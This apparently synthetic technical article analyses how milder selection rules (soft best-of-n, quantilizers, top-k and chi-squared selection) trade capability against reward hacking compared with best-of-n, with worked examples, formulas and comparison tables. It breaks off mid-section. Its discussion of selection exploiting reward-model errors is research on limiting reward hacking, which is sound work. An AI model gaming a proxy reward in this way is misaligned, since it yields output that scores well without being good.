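# How to measure fairly what mild selection among a language model's answers costs in capability

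## The selection rules and the cost to be measured

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a prompt, and each run draws one answer from that distribution. Developers often draw several answers, score them with a second model and return the one with the highest score. This practice, called best-of-n sampling, needs no further training and is among the most common ways of steering a finished model. Its known weakness is that the scoring model makes mistakes, and drawing enough answers will turn up some that it scores too highly. Researchers have proposed milder rules, which favour high-scoring answers but don't always return the top one. Critics usually object that these rules reduce accuracy, since the top-scored answer is often the best. Whether they do, and by how much, depends on the two procedures being compared and the settings of each.

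### Candidates and rewards

The *reference model* is the language model that generates the answers, at one stated sampling temperature (the setting that controls how varied its answers are). Each answer drawn for a prompt is a *candidate*. The *proxy reward* is the score a rule uses to choose among candidates. It usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements of quality. The *true reward* is the quality one cares about, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between proxy and true (or "gold") rewards. The two sometimes coincide. If only the final number in a maths problem matters, a program that compares it with the known solution gives an *exact reward*, so no scoring errors can affect the selection.

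With a learned reward model, errors matter more as n grows. Suppose the reward model scores almost everything well but badly overrates one odd kind of answer, which the reference model produces once in a thousand draws. This barely changes the reward model's average error. But the odd answer appears among 4 candidates about 0.4% of the time and among 1,000 candidates about 63% of the time, and it wins whenever it appears. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) likewise attributes the weakness of best-of-n to reward models that are accurate only on typical samples. Khalaf and colleagues compare this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most.

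Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ran best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a general-purpose reward model to score the answers. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the proxy reward, which is the reward model's score, stayed high. The hacking threshold is the point where true reward starts to fall while proxy reward is still rising.

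### Five rules

Best-of-n is the hard rule:

1. Draw n candidates independently from the reference model.
2. Score each one.
3. Return the candidate with the highest proxy reward.

The only setting in best-of-n is n, the number of candidate answers. Huang and colleagues point out that a larger n makes it more likely that the candidates include a good answer, but also brings in rarer answers, on which the scorer is less reliable.

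*Soft best-of-n* keeps the first two steps and replaces the third with a weighted lottery. Candidate i, with proxy reward r_i, wins with probability

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

The number λ is the *selection strength*. At λ = 0 the pick is uniform, which is equivalent to drawing a single answer without selection. As λ goes to infinity, the rule becomes best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced the rule under the name soft best-of-n, though *Q-Probe* (2024) had already used a softmax pick with a learned probe as the scorer. Both papers show that as n grows with λ fixed, the distribution of the chosen answer approaches the reference model's distribution with each probability multiplied by exp(λ × proxy reward) and then rescaled. This "tilted" distribution has the highest expected proxy reward of any distribution with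 the same KL divergence from the reference model, a measure of average departure from that model.

At practical values of n, the rule may be some way from that limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, the 2025 paper bounds the gap by sinh²(λ/2)/n nats, in the notation used here. At λ = 5, getting the bound below 0.1 nats takes about 370 candidates. The true gap may be smaller, but the bound is too loose to support assuming that soft best-of-5 behaves like the ideal tilted distribution.

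A value of λ copied from a paper can mislead if the reward's scale or the notation differs. Because λ multiplies the reward, doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. Khalaf and colleagues write exp(λr), as above, while *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* writes exp(r/λ), so a small λ there is the greedy setting.

The *quantilizer* is older than either and comes from work on AI safety in the abstract. Jessica Taylor proposed it in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016), which her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced and summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Taylor's agent takes a random action from the top fraction of some trusted distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. Applied to a language model:

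1. Fix a fraction q, such as 0.1.
2. Find the score that only the top q of the reference model's answers reach.
3. Draw from the reference model until an answer reaches that score, and return it.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the quantilizer's exact form. Every answer above the cutoff gets its original probability divided by q, every answer below gets zero, and an answer at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains. This caps the increase in any answer's probability at a factor of 1/q, which is the purpose of the rule. If answers can do some non-negative harm that the proxy reward misses entirely, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times the reference model's expected harm, whatever the harm is. The quantilizer also has the highest expected proxy reward of any rule that satisfies the cap, because it gives the best-scored answers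 the largest increase allowed.

The guarantee is no use if ten times the reference model's harm is too much. Carey also shows that it depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. It holds if there is a limit to how far the proxy can underrate an answer, and fails otherwise.

Step 2 is hard to carry out exactly because nobody can list all the answers a language model might give. The cutoff can be estimated from a *candidate pool*, a large stored set of answers to the same prompt. A substitute that takes less compute is *top-k-of-n selection*, which draws n candidates, keeps the k with the highest proxy reward, and returns one of those k at random. With k = 1 this is best-of-n, and with k = n it is no selection. Top-2-of-20 approximates a 0.1-quantilizer, but its cutoff changes with each set of 20. Some sets may contain no answers from the true top tenth, in which case the rule returns a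 lower-ranked answer.

Huang and colleagues propose *chi-squared selection*, which they call InferenceTimePessimism. It starts from a trade-off: maximise expected proxy reward, minus β times a penalty for departing from the reference model. The penalty is the chi-squared divergence, half the average squared difference between 1 and the factor by which the rule changes an answer's probability. The solution multiplies the probability of answer y by

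$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(y) - c}{\beta}\right\}.$$

Weights rise in a straight line above the cutoff c and are zero below it, where soft best-of-n has weights that rise exponentially and never reach zero. The user sets β, and a small β is greedy. The cutoff then follows from the requirement that the weights average 1 over the reference model's answers, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. (The paper writes λ for this cutoff, which has nothing to do with selection strength.)

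As published, the procedure draws twice:

1. Draw N candidates and score them. Find the c at which their weights average 1.
2. Draw fresh candidates one at a time. Accept each with probability w(y)/M, where M is the weight an answer with the maximum possible reward would get.
3. Return the first accepted candidate. If N fresh candidates all fail, return one more draw without any selection.

### The rules on one set of candidates

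In an invented example, a scorer gives five answers to a maths problem, A to E, proxy rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Only B and C are correct, so the scorer has given its highest reward to a wrong answer.

For soft best-of-5 with λ = 5, the exponentials are 90.0, 54.6, 20.1, 7.4 and 4.5. They sum to 176.6, so A's chance is 90.0/176.6, or 0.51. The quantilizer calculation treats the five answers as the whole distribution, with probability 0.2 each. At q = 0.3, A's chance is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, and B, on the boundary, gets the remaining 0.33. At q = 0.4, the quantilizer and top-2-of-5 would give the same probabilities for this set. For chi-squared selection with β = 0.16, the cutoff is 0.5 and the weights are 2.5, 1.875, 0.625, 0 and 0. They average 1, so dividing them by five gives probabilities.

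| | A | B | C | D | E | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| No selection | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Best-of-5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft best-of-5, λ = 5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Top-2-of-5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
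| Chi-squared, β = 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last column depends entirely on which answers are wrong. If A were correct and B wrong, with every score unchanged, the selection probabilities would stay the same, but best-of-5 would be right every time and the mild rules between 50% and 67% of the time.

The results change again with an exact reward, which scores B and C at 1 and the rest at 0. Best-of-5 and top-2-of-5 then always return a correct answer. Soft best-of-5 does so 99% of the time at λ = 5 but only 64% of the time at λ = 1. Testing only λ = 1 could therefore suggest that soft selection lowers accuracy by 36 points, although raising λ to 5 would remove nearly all of that loss.

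The chi-squared row simplifies the published algorithm by picking from the same five candidates that set the cutoff. The published algorithm uses fresh draws instead. With a maximum reward of 1, it would accept a fresh A with probability 0.8, a fresh B with 0.6 and a fresh C with 0.2. If fresh draws land on the five answers equally often, it rejects all five draws about 15% of the time and falls back on an unselected sample. This lowers A's overall chance from 0.50 to about 0.46, so at small N the procedure selects more mildly than its formula implies.

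### Two temperatures

Papers use "temperature" for two unrelated settings. Sampling temperature flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities as the reference model writes, which affects the candidates it produces. The temperature in soft best-of-n acts on finished answers after they are scored. It is the reciprocal of the selection strength λ, so a high λ means a low selection temperature.

Changing the sampling temperature changes the reference model. The top tenth of answers at temperature 0.6 comes from a different distribution than the top tenth at temperature 1, and a quantilizer's cap on harm is relative to the distribution that supplied the candidates. At temperature 0 the candidates are in principle identical, so all five rules return the same answer. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which is about training rather than selection, sampled reference answers at temperature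 1 to stay faithful to the reference distribution, after early trials with a lower temperature and a tighter cut on unlikely tokens gave less varied rewards. It then evaluated the trained models at 0.6 and 0.7. A selection experiment that mixed temperatures in this way would have two reference models, which would cause part of any measured difference between rules.

### Alignment tax and the three differences

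The phrase "alignment tax" comes from the AI alignment community. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used it in a 2019 talk, crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky, for the extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT gave it a narrower use, for the benchmark performance a model lost when OpenAI trained it on human feedback. Both uses leave open what the safer system is up against. For selection rules the term needs two named methods:

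alignment tax = average true reward of the stated hard method − average true reward of the stated mild method

A positive tax means that mild selection loses capability. Both sides of the subtraction need a specified selection rule, settings and reference model. The formula excludes proxy reward because best-of-n has the highest proxy reward of any rule choosing from the same candidates, so a comparison on proxy reward would show a loss from mild selection even where it helped.

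Authors report at least three different quantities as what mild selection costs or gains:

- mild selection against hard selection at the same n;
- mild selection against hard selection at the n that suits hard selection best;
- mild selection against a single unselected sample.

The five answers are enough to distinguish these. Suppose the reference model can produce only A to E, each with probability one fifth, and can give the same answer more than once. Best-of-n is right when its best-scored draw is B or C, which happens with probability 0.8ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ. That is 40% for one draw, 48% for two and 45% for three, and it keeps falling with more draws because A is more likely to be among them. The mild rule here is top-2-of-6, which is right 43.6% of the time.

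| Comparator | Comparator's accuracy | Top-2-of-6 | Cost of the mild rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-6 (same n) | 25.8% | 43.6% | −17.8 points |
| Best-of-2 (hard selection's best n) | 48.0% | 43.6% | +4.4 points |
| One unselected sample | 40.0% | 43.6% | −3.6 points |

Mild selection does better than hard selection at the same n but worse than well-tuned hard selection. The exception is top-2-of-5, which is right 48.4% of the time and roughly matches well-tuned hard selection. Someone who saw only the top row would conclude that mild selection is a large free improvement, when taking the best of a third as many samples would have done better. For any fixed mild setting, hard selection at its best n is at least as good as at any other n, so the tax measured against it is at least as large as the tax measured at the same n.

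That comparison still favours hard selection if we tune the settings only for hard selection. If we also tune n and λ for soft best-of-n, its best expected true reward is at least that of best-of-n, because soft best-of-n with an infinite λ is the same as best-of-n. When the reward is exact, extra candidates never lower the expected true reward, so there is no turning point and the best n for hard selection is the largest the budget allows.

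Comparing against a single-sample baseline tests whether selection helps at all, and mild rules do not always beat that baseline. Carey trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a deliberately flawed proxy reward. The quantilizers beat an agent that optimised the proxy in all three. Compared with plain imitation of the demonstrations, which is equivalent to no selection, they did somewhat worse in two tasks, and in the third only the strictest quantilizer, at q = 0.01, did substantially better. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that soft selection scored about 8 to 9 points above the unselected policy at its better settings, but that most of this gain disappeared when selection was very soft. Neither this gain nor Carey's shortfall against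 imitation is an alignment tax, because both are measured against no selection.

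## Working out what cost to expect before running anything

The capability loss to expect from a mild rule depends mainly on how the proxy reward relates to the true reward. If the proxy is exact, no mild rule can beat hard selection on the same candidates, and simple probability gives the size of the loss. If the proxy is a learned reward model, a mild rule can do worse or better than hard selection, depending on how good the highest-scored answers really are.

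### Exact rewards

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call a reward model perfectly accurate if it ranks every pair of answers in the same order as the true reward. They prove that best-of-n reaches its highest possible expected true reward with such a model, for any reference model and any n. In any set of n candidates, the answer that such a model scores highest also has the highest true reward, so best-of-n returns the best answer in the set. No other reward model can do better on that set, so none can do better on average.

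The proposition compares reward models, but its proof also covers selection rules, since no rule can choose an answer better than the best one in the set. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses a closely related fact, that on a fixed set of candidates, best-of-n scores at least as high on the proxy reward as any other selection rule. When the reward is exact, the proxy is the same as the true reward, so a mild rule can match best-of-n but not beat it.

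Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks answers in the right order. Best-of-n uses only that order, but soft best-of-n also uses the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues built a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were close together, and found that it slowed down training. Such a model would also weaken soft selection, because shrinking every gap has the same effect as lowering λ.

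### Answers that are right or wrong

Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an exact checker supplies the scores, and each candidate is correct with probability p. Best-of-n fails only if all n candidates are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3 and n = 16, the accuracy is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7%.

Top-4-of-16 can fail even when the set contains a correct answer. If the number of correct candidates, K, is at least four, they fill the top four places and the rule is always right. If K is less than four, wrong answers fill the remaining places and the rule is right with probability K/4. Averaging over the binomial distribution of K gives 90.6%, a loss of 9.1 points.

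A true quantilizer does not have this problem at p = 0.3. Its accuracy is min(1, p/q), because the top fraction q of the reference model's answers contains only correct ones when q is at most p, and otherwise contains all the correct ones, which make up p/q of it. At q = 0.25 it therefore loses nothing. The 9.4 points between it and top-4-of-16 come entirely from estimating the cutoff with 16 candidates. Top-16-of-64, which keeps the same fraction, is right 97.7% of the time. Sriraman and Block state that the two procedures differ by at most 1/n in total variation, the largest gap in the probability of any event. With n = 16 that would allow only 6.3 points, so the bound can't be right as stated. Their proof uses the win rate under the proxy, which does stay within 1/n.

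Soft selection with unlimited candidates has accuracy

$$\frac{p\,e^{\lambda}}{p\,e^{\lambda} + 1 - p},$$

which at p = 0.3 is 76% for λ = 2 and 98.5% for λ = 5. Ideal chi-squared selection behaves more like the quantilizer. Solving its weight formula for rewards of 0 and 1 shows that it returns only correct answers whenever β is at most p, and is right with probability p(1 + (1 − p)/β) otherwise.

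The same settings give very different figures on harder prompts. In this table, the rules named "of-16" choose from 16 candidates, and the last four rows assume unlimited draws.

| Rule | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One unselected sample | 30% | 10% |
| Best-of-16 | 99.7% | 81.5% |
| Top-4-of-16 | 90.6% | 39.5% |
| Soft best-of-16, λ = 2 | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Soft best-of-16, λ = 5 | 97.7% | 76.7% |
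| Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | 100% | 40% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.25 | 100% | 46% |
| Soft selection, λ = 2 | 76.0% | 45.1% |
| Soft selection, λ = 5 | 98.5% | 94.3% |

Some of the ideal rules do better than best-of-16. That doesn't contradict the proposition, because they have more candidates to choose from.

The quantilizer with q = 0.25 loses no accuracy at p = 0.3, but at p = 0.1 it is right only 40% of the time, because correct answers fill only 40% of its top quarter. To avoid any loss, q must be no larger than p on the hardest prompt that matters. If the model solves that prompt once in a hundred tries, q must be 0.01, and the cap on the increase in any answer's probability rises from 4 to 100. Soft selection is less sensitive to difficulty, because the λ it needs grows only with the logarithm of the odds against a correct answer. For 99% accuracy with unlimited candidates, λ must be about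 5.4 at p = 0.3, 6.8 at p = 0.1 and 9.2 at p = 0.01.

Top-4-of-16 loses accuracy only on sets with one, two or three correct candidates. Such sets make up 24% of the total at p = 0.3 and 75% at p = 0.1. The loss is 0.3 points at p = 0.5 and peaks at about 42 points near p = 0.09. It falls to 11 points at p = 0.01, because on very hard prompts most sets contain no correct answer and every rule fails. The same rule could therefore lose almost no accuracy on one benchmark and a lot on another, even with a flawless checker on both.

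Predicting how much accuracy a quantilizer loses requires calculating the loss for each prompt and then averaging, because a benchmark's average accuracy is not enough. Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.3, half have p = 0.1, and q = 0.2. The quantilizer is right on every prompt with p = 0.3 and on half of those with p = 0.1, so its accuracy is 75%. Putting the average p of 0.2 into the formula would wrongly predict no loss.

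### Imperfect scores that are still worth maximising

Many checkers that look exact are only nearly so. Unit tests can miss edge cases, and checkers for maths benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid answers, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a checker that accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, in a system that returns a random accepted candidate. An accepted candidate is correct with probability

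$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)},$$

and no number of candidates can raise accuracy above that. If p = 0.3 and the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, the ceiling is 89.6%. With few candidates these errors hardly matter. The paper bounds the loss from wrong acceptances at n × f, and at n = 2 accuracy is 49.9%, against 51% with an exact checker.

This checker makes mistakes, but they are not enough to make the cost of mild selection negative as long as it is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. An accepted answer is then more likely to be right than a rejected one, so a mild rule loses accuracy by sometimes returning rejected answers.

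Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, reach a similar conclusion for graded scores. They consider questions with two possible answers, one correct, and score each answer with a weighted sum of several models' scores. The correct answer's lead over the wrong one, Z, varies between questions, and they assume it follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

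Taking the maximum is right whenever Z is positive. Sampling in proportion to the exponentials of the scores is right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Z)). Averaged over questions, with Φ for the standard normal cumulative distribution, this gives

$$\text{maximum: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{sampling: about } \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{8/\pi + \sigma^2}}\right).$$

The best weights maximize μ/σ. Multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change μ/σ, so it doesn't affect the accuracy of taking the maximum, but it does affect the accuracy of sampling. With μ = σ = 1, taking the maximum is right 84% of the time and sampling about 70%. Multiplying the weights by 5 raises sampling to 83%. Sampling fully matches taking the maximum only as the weights go to infinity, because the two methods are then the same.

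If μ is positive, sampling loses accuracy overall because, for every amount z, the correct answer leads by z on more questions than it trails by z. Sampling picks the lower-scored answer equally often in both groups, so it loses accuracy in the first group at the same rate as it gains accuracy in the smaller second group. The same imbalance exists under a Cauchy distribution, a heavier-tailed alternative that Wang and colleagues use to extend their result on the best weights.

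This argument assumes there is no reward hacking. In the Gaussian model, the odds that the higher-scored answer is correct are e^(2μz/σ²) at a lead of z. These odds are always better than even and improve as the lead grows, so the most extreme scores are the most trustworthy. Wang and colleagues note that finite weights can be best when a model favours the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Suppose two questions are equally common, and the correct answer leads by 3 on one and trails by 1 on the other. Always picking the higher-scored answer is right half the time. Sampling with the scores multiplied by 0.83 is right 92% of the time on the first question and 30% on the second, or 61% overall. Sampling does better because a lead of 1 always favours the wrong answer in this example, and sampling picks the leading answer less often at a lead of 1 than at a lead of 3.

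### When the best-scored answers are worse

With a learned reward model, the effect of selection depends on whether true reward keeps rising with the proxy reward, even at the highest scores. A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still be unreliable among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose 30% of answers are correct and each group's scores are Gaussian, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. A correct answer then outscores a wrong one 71% of the time. (The reward models that Razin and colleagues trained ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own answers correctly.) Among answers scored 0, 28% are correct. The share rises to 49% at a score of 1.8 but falls to 20% at a score of 4, because wrong answers' scores vary more, so more of them are very high. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling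 for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, to describe when best-of-n keeps improving and when reward hacking sets in.

Khalaf and colleagues describe the possible shapes more generally by replacing each proxy reward with its percentile u among the reference model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and treating true reward as a function of u. The *percentile curve* here means the average true reward at each percentile. The percentile of the answer that best-of-n selects has density nuⁿ⁻¹ and averages n/(n + 1), which is the 94th percentile for n = 16 and the 99th for n = 100. A flaw found only in the top 0.1% of answers by proxy reward would affect 1.6% of selections at n = 16 and 9.5% at n = 100.

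Their theorem states that as selection strengthens, expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It has three conditions:

- Stronger selection must shift probability upwards consistently, so that the ratio of new to old probability rises with the percentile.
- The rate at which an answer's log-probability changes with selection strength must also rise with the percentile. For best-of-n this rate is 1/n + ln u, which is negative for low percentiles and positive for high ones.
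- True reward must be bounded.

Best-of-n meets the first two conditions, and so does the exponentially tilted distribution that soft best-of-n approaches as n grows. The slope of the percentile curve at its two ends determines which shape occurs.

| Case | Slope at the lowest scores | Slope at the highest scores | True reward as selection strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Up or flat | Up or flat | Rises |
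| Reward hacking | Up | Down | Rises, then falls |
| "Reward grokking" | Down | Up | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Down or flat | Down or flat | Falls |

The theorem needs a correction because a bounded true reward is not enough for it to hold. Suppose answers are correct only between the 50th and 80th percentiles and in the top 1%. Best-of-n is then right 31% of the time at n = 1, 42% at n = 3, 18% at n = 15 and 63% at n = 100, which makes two turning points. The proof applies a classical theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n. Applied correctly, the classical theorem shows that under best-of-n and exponential tilting, true reward has no more turning points as selection strengthens than the percentile curve has. If the percentile curve rises throughout or has a single peak, the conclusion of Khalaf and colleagues holds.

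The table also needs care at the low end, because the slope at the lowest scores describes what happens as n approaches 0, and nobody can draw fewer than one candidate. Suppose the percentile curve rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the bottom tenth of answers, then falls linearly to 0. The table classifies this curve as reward hacking with an initial rise, but a single sample averages 0.50 and best-of-2 averages 0.37, so selection does harm from the first extra draw. Whether true reward initially rises as n increases from 1 depends on whether it is positively correlated with the logarithm of the percentile.

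### The hacking threshold and negative costs

In the reward-hacking case, the turning point is the hacking threshold. Khalaf and colleagues give an equation for it under each rule. For best-of-n, with r(u) for true reward at percentile u, the threshold is the n that solves

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

For soft selection, expected true reward is highest at the λ where true reward and score percentile have zero covariance among the answers returned at that λ. Below it, higher-scored answers tend to be better, so favouring them more raises true reward, while above it they tend to be worse.

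An example shows how much a mild rule can gain. Suppose that on every prompt the correct answers are exactly those whose reward-model scores fall between the 60th and 95th percentiles. The top 5% then have the highest scores but are all wrong. Best-of-n picks a correct answer with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ, which peaks at n = 5.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost against best-of-16 | Cost against best-of-5 |
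|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 44.0% | | |
| Best-of-5 | 69.6% | | |
| Top-6-of-16 | 77.0% | −33.0 points | −7.4 points |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 87.5% | −43.5 points | −17.9 points |
| Soft selection, λ = 5.8 | 65.2% | −21.2 points | +4.4 points |

Even with unlimited candidates, percentiles as scores, and its best λ, soft selection does worse here than best-of-5. The quantilizer does much better because it spreads probability evenly over the top 40%, so only an eighth falls on the bad answers. Soft selection weights percentiles exponentially, so it gives the most weight to the highest ones, which are wrong. But q = 0.4 was a convenient choice, made with knowledge of where the correct answers lie. If the curve had risen smoothly and dipped only slightly at the top, q = 0.4 would have been far too mild.

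Theorists disagree about how often to expect a mild rule to beat even well-tuned hard selection, largely because they measure different things. Huang and colleagues, who proposed chi-squared selection, judge rules by expected true reward and assume that the reward model has a small average squared error. Under those assumptions, best-of-n is suboptimal in general, though not when answers are either right or wrong. Sriraman and Block judge rules by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is truly better than a comparison answer. They measure the reward model's error as ε, the share of typical pairs that it misranks. Their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a target policy has one part for reward hacking, which grows roughly as n × ε, and another for good answers that n draws fail to find, which shrinks as n grows.

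They also prove that, in the worst case, no rule working from samples and scores can improve on well-tuned best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor. The example above is consistent with this, because a worst-case bound allows large gains on particular problems. For a quantilizer, the hacking part of the bound depends on 1/q instead of n. So the main theoretical advantage of quantile selection is that extra candidates do no harm, and the theory gives little reason to expect a higher peak. For right-or-wrong answers, where win rate and accuracy are equivalent, both pairs of assumptions support best-of-n at a well-chosen n.

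### Predicting the sign

The curve of best-of-n accuracy against n is enough to predict whether top-2-of-n, the mildest departure from hard selection, will be more or less accurate than best-of-n at the same n. Drawing n candidates, discarding one at random and returning the best-scored of the rest is the same as best-of-(n − 1). The result differs from best-of-n only when the discarded candidate was the top-scored one, in which case the second-best-scored is returned. So best-of-(n − 1) is more accurate than best-of-n exactly when the second-best-scored candidate is, on average, better than the top-scored one. Top-2-of-n beats best-of-n under the same condition.

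In the last example, best-of-n accuracy falls from 69.6% at n = 5 to 68.8% at n = 6. Top-2-of-5 should therefore be less accurate than best-of-5, and top-2-of-6 more accurate than best-of-6. Direct calculation gives 66.8% for top-2-of-5 and 71.1% for top-2-of-6.

The argument also holds for averages over prompts, because top-k selection depends only on ranks within each prompt. If the averaged percentile curve has a single peak, the argument extends to larger k. In that case, as long as best-of-n is still improving at n, no rule based on rank alone can beat best-of-n on the same candidates. The prediction is less certain for soft and chi-squared selection, as the two-question example showed, because they also depend on the size of the gaps between scores, which differs between prompts.

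The rule for predicting the sign is then:

- If the reward is exact, or true reward never falls as the percentile rises, expect a cost of zero or more at every n. For right-or-wrong answers, the formulas above give its size from the spread of p across prompts.
- If the reward is learned and best-of-n is still improving at the chosen n, expect a positive cost at equal n.
- If best-of-n is past its hacking threshold, as on the falling part of the GSM8K curves in *From Curiosity to Caution*, expect slightly milder selection to gain accuracy. Much milder selection may still lose, since it approaches an unselected sample.
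- If the comparison is with hard selection at its best n, the threshold doesn't determine the sign. A steep drop at the very top of the percentile curve favours a quantilizer, and a gentle decline favours best-of-n with fewer candidates.

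## Choosing what to hold equal: KL divergence, probability ratio or number of samples

An experimenter can match a mild rule to best-of-n by giving both the same number of candidates, the same KL divergence from the reference model, or the same limit on how much they may raise any answer's probability. Each choice leads to a different setting for the mild rule, and the rule that ranks first under one choice can rank last under another.

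Comparing the highest true reward that each rule can reach requires no matching. The peak has the same height whether the reward is plotted against n, λ or KL divergence, because changing the horizontal axis only stretches the curve sideways. Matching matters when comparing the true reward that rules achieve at a given departure from the reference model.

### Each rule on the percentile scale

As before, u is the percentile of an answer's proxy reward among the reference model's answers. If scores are never tied and no single answer is very likely, u is uniformly distributed under the reference model. A selection rule replaces this flat distribution with a density w(u), which is also the factor by which the rule multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u. Four measures follow from it:

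- The mean percentile is the average of u among selected answers. It equals the chance that a selected answer outscores a fresh draw from the reference model.
- The KL divergence is the average of ln w(u) among selected answers.
- The chi-squared divergence is the average of (w(u) − 1)² among the reference model's answers. This is the definition in Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, and it is twice the penalty that Huang and colleagues use.
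- The largest probability ratio is the maximum of w(u).

For best-of-n, the selected answer falls below percentile u only if all n candidates do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density nuⁿ⁻¹, whose logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Since ln u averages −1/n among selected answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The density is highest at u = 1, where it equals n.

A quantilizer has density 1/q over the top fraction q and zero elsewhere. The logarithm of the density is ln(1/q) wherever the density is positive, so the KL divergence is also ln(1/q).

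Soft best-of-n approaches the exponential tilt as the number of candidates grows. With percentiles u as scores, the tilt's density is proportional to e^(λu). The density of chi-squared selection rises linearly from zero. With percentiles as scores and β no greater than 1/2, the rise starts at percentile 1 − a, where a = √(2β).

| Rule | Density w(u) | Mean percentile | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest ratio |
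|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | nuⁿ⁻¹ | n/(n + 1) | ln n − (n − 1)/n | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | n |
| Exponential tilt | λe^(λu)/(e^λ − 1) | m = 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ | λm − ln((e^λ − 1)/λ) | (λ/2)(e^λ + 1)/(e^λ − 1) − 1 | λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1 + a)/a² above 1 − a | 1 − a/3 | ln(2/a) − 1/2 | 4/(3a) − 1 | 2/a |
| Quantilizer | 1/q above 1 − q | 1 − q/2 | ln(1/q) | 1/q − 1 | 1/q |

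### The ranking depends on the axis

Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 7.26 and a largest probability ratio of 16. The next table shows the mean percentile each of the other rules reaches when it matches best-of-16 on each of these measures in turn. The other rules have unlimited candidates.

| Rule | Equal KL (1.84 nats) | Equal chi-squared (7.26) | Equal largest ratio (16) |
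|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Exponential tilt | 0.941 (λ = 17.0) | 0.939 (λ = 16.5) | 0.938 (λ = 16) |
| Chi-squared | 0.935 (a = 0.194) | 0.946 (a = 0.161) | 0.958 (a = 0.125) |
| Quantilizer | 0.920 (q = 0.160) | 0.939 (q = 0.121) | 0.969 (q = 0.0625) |

The quantilizer comes last at equal KL and first at an equal largest probability ratio. This reversal occurs for large n as well as at n = 16. For large n, best-of-n falls short of the 100th percentile by about 1/n, while a quantilizer falls short by about 1.36/n at equal KL and by 0.5/n at an equal largest ratio.

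Comparing best-of-16 with a 1/16-quantilizer matches the largest probability ratio, but the quantilizer then has a KL divergence of 2.77 nats, against 1.84 for best-of-16. Comparing it with a 0.16-quantilizer matches KL divergence, but the quantilizer's largest ratio is then 6.3, against 16 for best-of-16. Either comparison can be fair, but they measure different things, and a single figure for the capability lost by quantilizing conflates them.

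All these figures are about the proxy reward, so an advantage here may turn into a loss of true reward beyond the hacking threshold.

### Why each rule wins on its own axis

Each of the limits leaves a different best way to raise the mean percentile.

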